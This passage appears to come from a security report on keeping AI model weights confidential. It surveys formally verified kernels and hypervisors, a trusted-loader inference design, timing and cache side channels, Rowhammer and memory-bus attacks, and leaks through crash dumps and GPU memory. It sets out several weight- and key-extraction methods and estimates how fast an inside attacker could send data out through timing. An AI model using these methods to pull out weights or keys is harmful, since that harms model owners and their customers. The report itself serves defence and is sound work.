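The theorem protects the contents of other partitions, but not the fact that they ran. seL4 gives the partitions fixed turns in a fixed order, so each partition can infer when the others ran, and a definition that ruled out this inference would be impossible to satisfy. The scheduler may influence every partition but may not be influenced by any of them, because otherwise any partition could use it to send data to any other.

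The unwinding condition allows $p$'s contents after one step to depend only on the earlier state of $p$ and the scheduler, plus that of the running partition if the policy lets it send to $p$. If the policy doesn't, an earlier theorem about integrity shows that the step leaves $p$ unchanged. The case where the policy does allow sending took most of the effort. When the kernel switches partitions, for example, the processor's registers and a shared memory page must not retain anything from the previous partition. Notifications were among the hardest parts. To deliver one, the kernel reads data about the receiver that must not reach the sender, so the researchers had to show that the result visible to the sender does not depend on that data.

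The proof also revealed a leak that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Programs refer to objects such as memory pages through capabilities, which are permissions that the kernel stores. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it is deleted. If two partitions have capabilities to the same object, one can delete its own and tell from the result whether the other still has one. The researchers left the code unchanged and instead required the setup to include a spare copy of every such capability, stored where no partition can reach it, so that no partition ever deletes the last one.

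The theorem also requires a machine with a single processor that only the timer may interrupt, so programs have to keep checking their devices for new data. No device may use direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write main memory without going through the processor.

The 2013 proof also assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and 450 lines of assembly are correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the kernel's binary behaves as its C code specifies, which removes most of the need to trust the compiler. The verification company Proofcraft has since completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, a post on the project's forum.

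The information-flow work took 51 person-months. About 26 went into the security proofs, which fill 27,756 lines, two into a new scheduler, and 23 into removing arbitrary choices from the model of the kernel. In several places, the kernel made a visible decision using internal data that the model left out, so the model represented the decision as an arbitrary choice. A kernel that based the same decision on a secret would also have fitted the model.

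These figures don't include two earlier proofs that the work builds on. Proving that the C code matches the model took about 25 person-years, and proving the integrity theorem took 10 person-months. With those included, the total is about 30 person-years for 8,830 lines, or roughly 300 lines per person-year.

The theorem doesn't cover timing or any hardware state missing from the formal model. Murray and colleagues give the example of moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears. One partition could leave data in those registers for the next, and the proof might still succeed.

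On a weight server, seL4 could enforce the channel-control policy, which allows the weights to reach the network only through the release component. However, seL4 could not limit what that component sends.

### What later systems allow to leave

Other projects have dealt with intended release in several ways. Costanzo, Shao and Gu (2016) verified mCertiKOS, a small kernel written in C and assembly, and avoided intended release by disabling messages between processes. Komodo (2017) is a verified program that protects enclaves, or trusted execution environments, on Arm processors. Nickel (2018) is a kernel design tool that searches a kernel's interface for leaks and produces a counterexample when it finds one. Its developers used it to build a kernel called NiStar. A 2022 project verified the firmware behind Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which protects virtual machines called realms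 from the hypervisor that runs them.

| System | Whose data, and from whom | What may leave |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2013) | A partition's, from other partitions | Anything, over permitted channels |
| Ironclad Apps (2014) | A remote user's, from outsiders | The output that the specification gives |
| mCertiKOS (2016) | A process's, from other processes | Nothing |
| Komodo (2017) | An enclave's, from the operating system and other enclaves | Its return value and its reason for stopping |
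| NiStar (2018) | Labelled data, from programs without the right label | Whatever the label's owner releases |
| SeKVM (2021) | A virtual machine's, from the rest of the hypervisor and other virtual machines | Data it shares on purpose |
| Arm firmware (2022) | A realm's, from the hypervisor and other realms | Data it shares on purpose |
| Nitro Isolation Engine (2025) | A virtual machine's, from other customers and the rest of the hypervisor | Flows on a list of permitted releases |

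All the research systems in the table leave timing out of their proofs.

Ironclad Apps, from Microsoft Research, comes closest to what a weight server needs. A remote user can check that a machine is running the verified software before sending it any data. The proofs cover everything from the kernel and drivers up to the applications, one of which hashes passwords. An application may send out a value that depends on a secret only if its specification gives exactly that value as the output. A weight server would follow the same rule, with $F$ as its specification.

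KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, is far too large to verify whole, so Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, split it into a core of about 3,800 lines and a set of untrusted services. They proved that the core protects the virtual machines even if the services are hostile. The proof compares two runs of the system. Where a virtual machine releases data on purpose, the proof replaces that data with values that are the same in both runs, so that only other differences count as leaks. But the proof allows a virtual machine to release any data on purpose, so an inference program running inside one could release its weights.

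Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses a similar split commercially. Its Nitro Isolation Engine sits beneath the hypervisor on servers with Graviton5 processors. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, only this component mediates access to customers' data, and the rest of the hypervisor has to go through its small set of commands. The engineers wrote it in a restricted form of the programming language Rust, which they defined mathematically in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

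*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes the confidentiality theorem as noninterference up to "permitted flows of declassified information". If two runs look the same to an observer at the start, they continue to look the same except for differences explained by permitted releases. To know what the theorem guarantees, a customer also has to read the list of those releases.

Mulligan's announcement put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines, and Becker, Chong and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in 2026. Checking the proofs is much faster than writing them. *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article about the proof assistant, reports that an ordinary laptop checked a quarter of a million lines in half an hour.

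In the announcement, AWS claimed that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but its later accounts are narrower. Becker and colleagues say the proofs cover the main commands for managing virtual machines, power management, and part of the error handling. The proofs don't yet cover the management of PCI devices, which matters here because servers usually attach AI accelerators as PCI devices. AWS also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. It plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which would be a useful check because the claims so far are the company's own.

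### Proofs at the level of the wires

A hardware security module is a small device that stores a secret, such as a key, and answers requests that depend on it. A weight server does much the same with model weights. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) verified three hardware security modules with a framework called Knox. Each proof covers all of the device's hardware and software.

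The specification of such a device is a short program with methods that take arguments and return values. The attacker, however, deals with wires. As Athalye explained in a 2023 talk of the same title, information-preserving refinement relates what happens on the wires to the specification's methods. Let $k$ be the secret and $w$ the signals that the attacker puts on the input wires, clock cycle by clock cycle. There must be an emulator, $\mathrm{Emu}$, with

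$$\mathrm{Wires}(k, w) = \mathrm{Emu}^{\mathrm{Spec}(k)}(w) \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } w.$$

The emulator can call the specification's methods but can't read $k$. If it can still reproduce every output signal, the wires reveal nothing beyond what the methods reveal. This is the same ideal box, except that the client also sees the electrical signals.

Suppose version B of the toy server is such a device. Its circuit puts the full score on the output wires for one clock cycle before replacing it with the sign. For the query $(1, 0)$, the weights $(3, -2)$ produce 3 and then +, while $(5, -1)$ produce 5 and then +. The emulator receives only + from the specification in both cases, so no emulator can reproduce both outputs, and the proof fails. A proof about the value the software returns would miss this leak, because that value is correct. Comparing every clock cycle also makes the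 definition cover timing, which the kernel proofs leave out.

The emulator shows only that the device doesn't reveal too much. A device that never answered would pass, so Athalye and colleagues also prove correctness, meaning the device gives the answers its specification requires. Developers write the emulator themselves, in a small language made for the purpose.

A proof for a weight server would need to limit how often the emulator can call $F$. As with obfuscation, an emulator with unlimited calls could learn both of version A's weights from two queries, so the definition would accept a server that prints them. The theorem should therefore allow the emulator one call to $F$ per client query, or the specification should count queries and enforce the limit itself.

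The equation above works unchanged for sampling if the seed is an explicit input. If the device draws its own random numbers, the definition has to account for probabilities. Zhao (2024) developed a version for this case in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Size is the main obstacle. Knox compares the circuit, including its software, directly with the specification. The automatic solver can't do this for public-key cryptography because the optimised code differs too much from the mathematics. A successor, Parfait, adds intermediate levels between the specification and the circuit, so each comparison is smaller. Even so, these devices have a short list of methods and a small processor, unlike an AI accelerator.

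### A theorem for a small trusted loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that would leave only a small part to verify. Most of the inference server is untrusted and can change often. A small loader, running in its own virtual machine, decrypts the weights and prompts, sends them to the accelerator, and returns encrypted results. The loader contains nothing specific to any model's architecture. It accepts accelerator programs only if they are signed by Anthropic's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

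A separate keyserver holds the decryption keys. It releases them only after measurements taken while the machine starts up show that it is running the approved loader with debugging switched off.

The aim is that if the loader runs correctly, the data stays confidential whatever the rest of the system does. SeKVM and the Nitro engine have the same division between a small core and an untrusted remainder, and a theorem in the style of Knox would suit it. Let $G(p, \theta, x)$ be the output of accelerator program $p$ on the weights $\theta$ and input $x$, or an error code if $p$ has no valid signature. Let $a$ be any sequence of requests that the untrusted side sends to the loader. The theorem would require an emulator with

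$$\mathrm{Obs}(\theta, a) \approx \mathrm{Emu}^{G(\cdot,\, \theta,\, \cdot)}(a) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } a,$$

and one call to $G$ per request. The sign $\approx$ replaces equality because the loader encrypts its messages, which protects them only against attackers with limited computing power.

This theorem would be worth having, but it protects the weights only as well as the signed programs do. It would still hold if a signed program copied the weights into its output. A program that looks harmless can also reveal the weights. Suppose it multiplies a weight matrix by a vector the caller supplies, which is an ordinary step of inference, and returns the result. A caller who supplies $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ gets the first column of the matrix, and can get the other columns the same way.

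So we need to prove a second theorem, that no sequence of signed programs reveals more than $F$ to anyone who can decrypt the results. The simplest way to make this true is to sign only complete programs that go from the prompt to the sampled tokens. Alternatively, the loader could encrypt intermediate results with a key it never shares.

Neither Anthropic nor its white paper with Pattern Labs reports a proof of either theorem. Anthropic relies on code review and signatures, and the white paper adds source-code audits and reproducible builds. Anthropic presents the design as an early sketch. Of the verified systems above, Ironclad Apps and the Knox devices have theorems of the right form, but none of the verified systems runs a language model. A loader would be convenient to verify, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed one could serve many models and rarely need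 changing, so its proof would rarely need repair.

Confidentiality would still depend on the keyserver. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start an old, flawed version of the trusted program that the keyserver still accepts. A proof about the current version would not rule out this attack.

### What would stay unproved

A proof about the loader would have to assume that the accelerator runs the program it receives and returns only the result, much as the seL4 proof assumes that the processor works. The assumption about the accelerator covers far more, including its memory and built-in firmware. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, flaws in the hardware, firmware or driver could let the main processor read protected memory, or let an attacker load another program that reads the weights from inside the accelerator. Data left in accelerator memory when one program replaces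 another would be the same kind of problem as the forgotten registers in seL4.

Existing kernel proofs are also hard to apply to accelerators. seL4's theorem requires direct memory access (DMA) to be off, but accelerators normally use DMA to fetch their data. Murray and colleagues hoped that IOMMUs, circuits that restrict which parts of memory a device can reach, might eventually allow this condition to be relaxed.

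Anthropic also relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator are not yet well established. A verified hypervisor would reduce part of that reliance. Another option is an accelerator that decrypts the weights itself, so the host computer only passes encrypted data along. That removes the host's software from the trusted computing base but makes the owner depend even more on the accelerator's firmware.

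The numerical code poses a different problem because programmers rearrange matrix multiplications for speed, which changes the rounding. If $F$ fixes the order of every addition, someone has to prove that the fast code gives exactly the same results as that order, and repair the proof whenever the code changes. If $F$ is defined as whatever the signed program computes, there is nothing to prove, and any leak in the program becomes part of $F$. A more modest goal is to prove that the program outputs only token numbers. This would stop it from copying out the weights directly, though the tokens could still encode them.

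seL4's rate of 300 lines per person-year gives a rough idea of the cost. A loader of 5,000 lines would take about 17 person-years, while a million lines of driver and numerical code would take more than 3,000. Better tools have probably lowered both figures since 2013, but the second job would still be 200 times the size of the first.

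## What leaks through timing and shared hardware?

Even a proof of the loader and all the numerical code would not cover how long that code takes to run, because such proofs model the values a program computes. Heiser, Klein and Murray acknowledge in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that seL4's verification "has no concept of time". Two runs that are identical in the proof's model can therefore take different times.

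Suppose a programmer speeds up version B of the toy server by skipping multiplications by zero:

```
score := 0
if w1 ≠ 0 then score := score + w1 * x1
if w2 ≠ 0 then score := score + w2 * x2
if score ≥ 0 then reply := + else reply := −
```

The query $(1, 1)$ produces + with both the weights $(3, -2)$ and the weights $(3, 0)$, so a proof that compares the replies doesn't distinguish the two. But the second run does one fewer multiplication. If a multiplication takes four clock cycles, the reply arrives at least four cycles sooner, and a client with a precise enough clock learns that one of the weights is zero.

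Giving each instruction a fixed duration in the formal model of the processor would not be enough, because the same instruction can take different times on a real processor. A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and reading data that isn't there takes much longer. It also has circuits that predict which instructions come next. How fast a program runs therefore depends on what it did earlier and on what other programs did on the same hardware. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that these features, which engineers call microarchitectural, lie below the agreed interface between hardware and software, which has never specified how fast anything happens.

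### What a client or a co-tenant can measure

A remote client can only time the replies. Network delays add noise to the measurements, but the client can repeat a query and average the times. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) credits Duddu and colleagues with finding that neural networks with different numbers of layers take different times to run. Response times can therefore reveal something about a model's architecture.

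Response times can also defeat a rule in the release policy. The imaginary company rounds the number of reasoning tokens up to the next 100. If its model writes 100 tokens a second, a client who can time the wait before the answer to within 50 milliseconds can work out the actual number to within about five tokens.

Many timing attacks on language-model services target other customers' prompts. *PolicySniff* (2026) cites several that exploit shared caches. A server can save its intermediate results for one prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so a quick response suggests that somebody recently sent that text. A provider has to prevent these attacks to protect its customers, but they don't reveal the weights.

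A co-tenant can measure more because it shares hardware with the server. It fills part of a cache with its own data, lets the server run, and then times how long it takes to read that data back. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the server used.

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, used this to recover the architecture of image classifiers running on an ordinary processor, with the attacker's program on the same chip. Standard software multiplies large matrices in blocks of a known size, so an attacker who counts the blocks learns the size of each matrix, and the sizes reveal the layers. For example, a 64 × 576 matrix of filters, in a layer whose input has 64 channels, must contain 3 × 3 filters, because $\sqrt{576/64} = 3$ (*Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, 2026). For the VGG classifier, Yan and colleagues cut the number of possible architectures from over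 $10^{35}$ to 16. The 2026 survey starts with $5.4 \times 10^{12}$ possibilities for VGG-16 but also ends at 16.

Cache Telepathy recovers no weights, and large language models run mostly on accelerators, but these have shared hardware too. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns a channel between separate GPUs in one machine. It cites a separate 2026 attack on the cache partitioning in MIG, Nvidia's feature for dividing one GPU among several users, so even hardware sold as partitioned needs to be checked for leaks.

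Some co-tenants can read parts of the weights themselves through Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips in which repeated access to one row of cells disturbs the neighbouring rows. *DeepSteal* (2021) describes an attack that uses this fault to recover some of the bits of each layer's weights, then trains a substitute model whose weights must stay close to the recovered bits. Training fills in the rest, so a partial leak can help an attacker more than its size suggests.

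*GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer on a GPU's own memory to gain read access to all of it. The researchers shared a GPU with models of around 7 billion parameters from four families and copied out weights. They used simple statistics, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, to identify a model's family, even after fine-tuning. They left recovering a working model to future work, but an attacker who can read all of a GPU's memory can read every weight stored there. Kernel proofs depend on the assumption that programs can reach memory only through the permitted operations, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption.

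An attacker who controls the host machine can observe a program even when it runs inside a trusted execution environment. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports recovering weights and biases from partial records of which memory the protected program accessed. As the title suggests, the leak comes from activation functions, the simple operations between a network's layers. The paper reports that its attack does better than equation solving of the kind Tramèr and colleagues used, which needs around 100 queries per parameter on simple classifiers.

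### What someone in the building can measure

A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions vary with the work it does. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) shows that a GPU's magnetic emissions follow the steps of a network closely enough to reveal its structure. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovers the weights and biases themselves from the electromagnetic emissions of edge GPUs, the small kind built into devices. *Kraken* (2026) covers electromagnetic attacks on neural networks from both near the device and farther away.

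These results don't show that the same attacks would work on a frontier model. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* argues that extracting weights by power analysis is harder than people think. Researchers developed the method to extract cryptographic keys, which are short and which a processor uses repeatedly. A large model can have trillions of weights spread across many accelerators running at the same time, and an attacker would have to separate the accelerators' signals.

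Attacks on the keys that protect a weight server are closer to practical use. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to place a device between the processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device costs under $1,000 and can inspect all traffic to DDR5 memory, the type used in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on the older DDR4 memory, had appeared weeks before.

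Intel and AMD encrypt the memory traffic deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can recognise repeated values, and the researchers used this to extract cryptographic keys from fully updated machines. Some of these were attestation keys, which a machine uses to prove that it is running approved software in a protected environment. The researchers also showed that an attacker with stolen attestation keys can run AI workloads without protection while appearing to use Nvidia's confidential computing.

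This matters for a design like Anthropic's, in which a keyserver releases the weights' decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. If the keyserver has no other way to identify its own machines, an attacker with a stolen attestation key could get it to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The attack would work even if the loader's code were proved correct, because the attacker never runs that loader.

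SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. The owner of the weights must then rely on whoever controls access to the building, and on a keyserver that also checks a machine's location and owner.

### Time protection

An operating system can stop one program from learning about another through timing only if it controls the hardware that both use. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) proposed a general way to do this and built it into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel must either give each partition its own part of any shared hardware or reset that hardware when it switches between partitions.

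The kernel can divide large caches by choosing which memory addresses each partition gets. It can't divide the smallest caches or the predictors, so it clears them at every switch. Clearing a cache takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data. To keep the clearing time from revealing this, the kernel always waits as long as clearing could possibly take. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel. Without separate copies, two programs with no shared memory could communicate at 395 bits per second, because one could detect which kernel functions the other had used.

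The table shows how much each channel carried on an Intel processor, in thousandths of a bit per measurement.

| Shared hardware | Unprotected | With time protection |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code in the largest cache | 790 | 0.6 |
| Smallest data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 |
| Branch predictor history | 1,000 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 |

Ge and colleagues believe that most of the remaining leak in the second-level cache came from the prefetcher, which loads data before a program asks for it. When they switched off the prefetcher, the figure fell to 6.4.

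The protection had a fairly small effect on speed. Switching partitions took 30 microseconds plus the added waiting time, instead of less than one microsecond, but switches usually happen only every 10 to 100 milliseconds. Most test programs ran less than 2% slower with half the cache. One program, tested with an attacker on the same core, ran 5.5% slower with all the protections on.

If programs might be communicating on purpose, the design allows only one partition to run at a time, even on a processor with many cores. Otherwise one program could signal to another by slowing down the shared memory bus. An owner of valuable weights can avoid much of this trouble by renting whole machines, which removes the other tenants. Partitions inside the server, such as the one that runs the status page, still need to be kept apart.

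The Intel and Arm processors that Ge tested also lack instructions to clear some of their internal state. Researchers at ETH Zürich therefore added an instruction, `fence.t`, to processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. It clears all the state inside a core that software cannot see, then waits until a fixed time has passed. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff and Schneider, 2022) reports a slowdown of about 2% on a simple core. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) reports a 1.0% slowdown for a later version on a more complex core that runs instructions out of order.

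### A proof about time without a clock

Measurements can show that a channel exists, but they can't prove that none is left. Such a proof seems to require an exact model of the processor, which manufacturers don't publish. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to avoid needing one.

The proof uses the set of all memory addresses that a partition might touch. If these all lie in the partition's own memory, accesses to them affect only its own part of the divided caches, and the hardware resets everything else at the switch. The exact order of the reads and writes then makes no difference to the next partition. The proof therefore works without predicting how long anything takes, and the set can safely include addresses that the program never uses.

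The result is that a kernel prevents these leaks if its model meets the condition on addresses and the hardware actually divides and resets its state. The work also exposed a weakness in the earlier design, in which Ge and colleagues tried to put a shared part of the cache into a known state by reading certain data in a fixed order. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no sequence of ordinary reads can guarantee this unless the cache's rule for discarding data is known.

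The condition has not yet been proved for seL4 itself. Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026) described that proof as still in progress, even for the abstract model of the kernel. The first attempt broke existing seL4 proofs in at least 685 places, so the researchers switched to a less disruptive method. Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*, says that a company called PlanV will verify the hardware side of `fence.t`.

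The current work covers a single core and partitions that never communicate, but a weight server must pass answers from the model to the release component. Even a one-way message can leak information back to the sender, because the time it takes to send depends on the receiver's state. Sison reports that copying the data between separate buffers closes this channel but adds 19 to 34% overhead per page of memory. That overhead would be acceptable for a weight server's answers, which are only a few kilobytes long.

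### Constant-time code and hardware contracts

An operating system can't prevent a leak if a program's own running time depends on its secrets, as with the toy server that skips zeros. Programmers of cryptographic software avoid this with constant-time programming. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) states the rule that secrets must never determine which instruction runs next or which address the program accesses, or be passed to an operation whose duration depends on its input.

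The toy server can follow the rule by always doing both multiplications. The last line still branches on the score, but this reveals only the score's sign, which the client gets anyway. Ordinary matrix multiplication in a language model is also close to constant-time, because the program reads and multiplies every weight in the same order each time. Shortcuts such as skipping zeros break the rule.

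Constant-time code can still leak on a processor that runs instructions before it knows they are needed. When the processor reaches a branch, it predicts the outcome and starts on the instructions that would follow. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it read stays in the cache. The Spectre attacks of 2018 used this to make programs read secrets they would never have read in normal operation, and then recovered those secrets through the cache.

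Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed that hardware makers and programmers agree on exactly what a processor may reveal. Let $C(\theta, x)$ be the list of events that the contract allows an attacker to see when a program runs with weights $\theta$ and input $x$, such as the branches taken and the addresses read. Let $H(\theta, x)$ be what an attacker can actually measure. For a given program, the hardware must satisfy

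$$\text{if } C(\theta_1, x) = C(\theta_2, x), \text{ then } H(\theta_1, x) = H(\theta_2, x).$$

This has the same form as delimited release, with $C$ in place of $F$. The hardware maker proves that the processor satisfies the contract. The programmer proves that $C$ is the same for any two sets of weights with the same permitted answers. Together, the two proofs extend the guarantee for the weight server to everything in $H$, including time.

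The contracts above are for general-purpose processors. An accelerator would need its own, covering its caches, scheduler and links to other chips. Knox needs no separate contract because it compares every clock cycle, but only for very small devices. A timing contract also doesn't cover power use or emissions, which can vary with the numbers being multiplied even when the timing doesn't.

### Shortcuts in language-model serving

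Several techniques that make language models faster also make their timing depend on the weights.

In many large models, a part called the router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. If the accelerator that holds a popular expert is busy, tokens sent there have to wait, so a delay reveals something about the router's choice. The delay also depends on other customers' queries at that moment.

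With early exit, the model skips its remaining layers once an intermediate result looks certain enough, so a token that arrives quickly is likely one the model gave a high probability. The imaginary company withholds log-probabilities from ordinary clients, but token timing would give them a rough substitute.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If the draft model proposes four tokens, the client may receive a burst of one to five. The size of each burst shows how well the two models agree. Suppose the draft model gives three tokens the logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, a large model with the same logits accepts every proposal, while one with logits 0, 1 and 2 accepts only 42.5%. The size of each burst can carry up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, in addition to what the text reveals.

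The server could hide all these differences by sending tokens at fixed intervals. Suppose 99% of tokens take 20 milliseconds and the rest take 60. A 500-token answer normally takes about 10 seconds. On a fixed schedule, the server has to allow 60 milliseconds for every token, so the answer takes 30 seconds. Speculative decoding would no longer save the customer any time, because in the worst case each check yields only one token. The schedule also has to allow for the busiest hour, since a single late token would break it.

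A less demanding method is to hold back the whole answer and send it at the next multiple of five seconds. This adds 2.5 seconds on average, and customers can no longer read the answer while the model writes it. If no answer takes more than a minute, there are 12 possible sending times, so the timing reveals at most $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits per answer. By contrast, if a client could distinguish two delays for each token, 500 streamed tokens could carry 500 bits. Holding back the answer would be reasonable for long unattended tasks but poor for conversation.

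### How much a slow channel can carry

An inside attacker could deliberately send out data by varying the server's speed. The kernel channel that Ge and colleagues measured carried 395 bits per second, and they made no great effort to increase that rate. Time protection reduced the leak to 0.0006 bits per measurement, or 0.3 bits per second at one measurement every two milliseconds. They regard this as negligible, though it is slightly more than noise alone would explain under their statistical test.

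| Secret | At 395 bits per second | At 0.3 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1-terabyte weight file | about 640 years | about 845,000 years |
| 256-bit decryption key | 0.65 seconds | 14 minutes |

These times assume the attacker uses the channel perfectly and someone can receive the signal. An attacker who controlled 1,000 servers, each leaking a different part of the file at 395 bits per second, would need about 234 days instead of 640 years. Even so, a slow timing channel is a poor way to steal the weights directly.

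Leaks through timing and shared hardware are a good way to steal the key that decrypts the weights. If an encrypted copy of the weights is stored with weaker protection, a thief who steals both the copy and the key has the whole model. The owner should guard encrypted copies almost as carefully as the weights, and keep the key in separate hardware that decrypts data without ever giving the key to the server's software.

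## How do logs, crash dumps and debugging tools expose weights?

A copy of a server's memory would contain the weights, and perhaps the key that decrypts them, in a single file, so an attacker who obtained it would not have to measure a faint timing signal many times. Ordinary servers write such files routinely. For example, when a program crashes, the operating system can save the program's memory so that engineers can find the fault.

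A confidentiality theorem covers such a file only if the specification lists the people who might read it. Suppose a programmer adds a line to version B of the toy server:

```
score := w1 * x1 + w2 * x2
write score to log
if score ≥ 0 then reply := + else reply := −
```

The client still gets only the sign, so every theorem about the client remains true. But an engineer who reads the log entries for $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ sees 4 and 1, and can solve for both weights just as a client of version A can.

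The specification therefore needs a condition for each observer $j$, such as the client, the engineer who reads the logs, the accelerator's manufacturer, and the next program to use the same memory. Let $e$ be everything that happens to the server, including crashes and restarts as well as queries and their seeds. Let $F_j$ be what observer $j$ may learn. For all $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$, $e$ and $j$:

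$$\text{if } F_j(\theta_1, e) = F_j(\theta_2, e), \text{ then } \mathrm{Obs}_j(\theta_1, e) = \mathrm{Obs}_j(\theta_2, e).$$

For most of these observers, $F_j$ can be constant, which makes the condition plain noninterference. $e$ should include crashes because a proof about normal runs doesn't cover the code that handles failures.

Observers can also pool what they learn. If the log is allowed to contain $w_1 + w_2$ and a report to the manufacturer is allowed to contain $w_1 - w_2$, neither reader alone can work out the weights. Together they know that the sum is 1 and the difference is 5, so the weights are $(3, -2)$. The owner therefore has to judge all the permitted outputs together.

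### From loading to shutdown

Each stage of a server's work can produce an output that nobody intended for an attacker.

| Stage | What the server does | Unintended output |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Reads the encrypted weight file | Log entries with layer names and sizes |
| Decrypt | Puts the key and plain weights in main memory | Swap file |
| Copy to accelerator | Moves the weights through temporary buffers | Buffers that still hold weights |
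| Answer prompts | Multiplies inputs by weights | Profiler records, detailed logs |
| Checkpoint | Saves a model, for example after fine-tuning | Unencrypted temporary file or backup |
| Crash | Saves its memory for engineers | Crash dump, accelerator core dump, report to a vendor |
| Shut down | Frees its memory or hibernates | Hibernation file, data left in the accelerator |

A swap file holds parts of memory that the operating system has moved to disk to make room. A hibernation file holds the contents of memory while the machine is off. Both can stay on the disk long after the server has stopped. An accelerator core dump is a crash dump of the accelerator's memory. Encrypting the original weight file does not protect copies of the weights in any of these files, because the server makes them after decryption.

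A thief can turn such a copy back into a working model. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered 30 models from copies of main and GPU memory with 100% accuracy, then ran them in another process. The models were for small standard datasets, including CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures. A frontier model is spread over many accelerators, so one machine's dump might contain only part of it, and the thief would have to fit the parts together.

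Engineers can configure the system to write smaller dumps, which hold little more than the data the program was using when it failed. These dumps leave out most of the weights, but a 256-bit decryption key takes up only 32 bytes and could easily still be in the dump.

### The missing Microsoft dump

The best-known example of a secret said to have escaped in a crash dump is a Microsoft signing key. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and places in China used the stolen key to forge login tokens and get into email accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts.

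*Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (Microsoft, September 2023) describes how attackers probably obtained a Microsoft signing key from a crash dump. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced the dump. The software should have removed the key, but a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which operations finish, left it in, and Microsoft's systems failed to detect it. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network, where another scan missed the key. The attackers later took over an engineer's account that had access to this environment. Microsoft had not kept logs long enough to have a record of the theft, but considered this the most probable route.

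In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also changed its account of the race condition, which it now said had affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure environment and that the attackers had found it in a debugging environment.

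The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concludes that Microsoft does not know how the attackers got the key, despite investigating 46 hypotheses. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that, soon after publishing its September account, it had realised the account was inaccurate. It did not correct the account publicly until the following March.

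The case shows how a crash dump could get past several safeguards, though it doesn't establish that one ever leaked the key. Microsoft took the possibility seriously enough to change its rules, which had not prohibited moving dumps out of the signing environment, and it now prohibits taking such material out of production. A weight server's owner would be wise to adopt the same rule, even without proof that a dump leaked the key.

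### Memory that nobody clears

Programs usually release memory without erasing it, so the next program to use that memory may be able to read what is left. LeftoverLocals, the GPU flaw that RAND cites, exposes data this way in local memory, a small, fast store inside each of the GPU's compute units. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes an attack program of fewer than 10 lines that copies whatever the previous program left there.

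They tested the attack on an AMD card running an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each of the model's 33 layers left behind about 2.5 megabytes of weights, so the attacker could collect around 80 megabytes while the model computed one result. That is less than 2% of the whole model, which takes up over 4 gigabytes at five bits per weight, but it was enough to identify which open model was running. The attacker could then download that model in full and use its weights, together with the leftover input to the last layer, to reconstruct the victim's conversation. This shortcut would fail against a secret model because the attacker could not download its weights.

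Sorensen and Khlaaf found the flaw on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Nvidia said its GPUs were not affected, and a test of one Nvidia card found only zeros. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on Nvidia hardware, which may be why the company now clears this memory.

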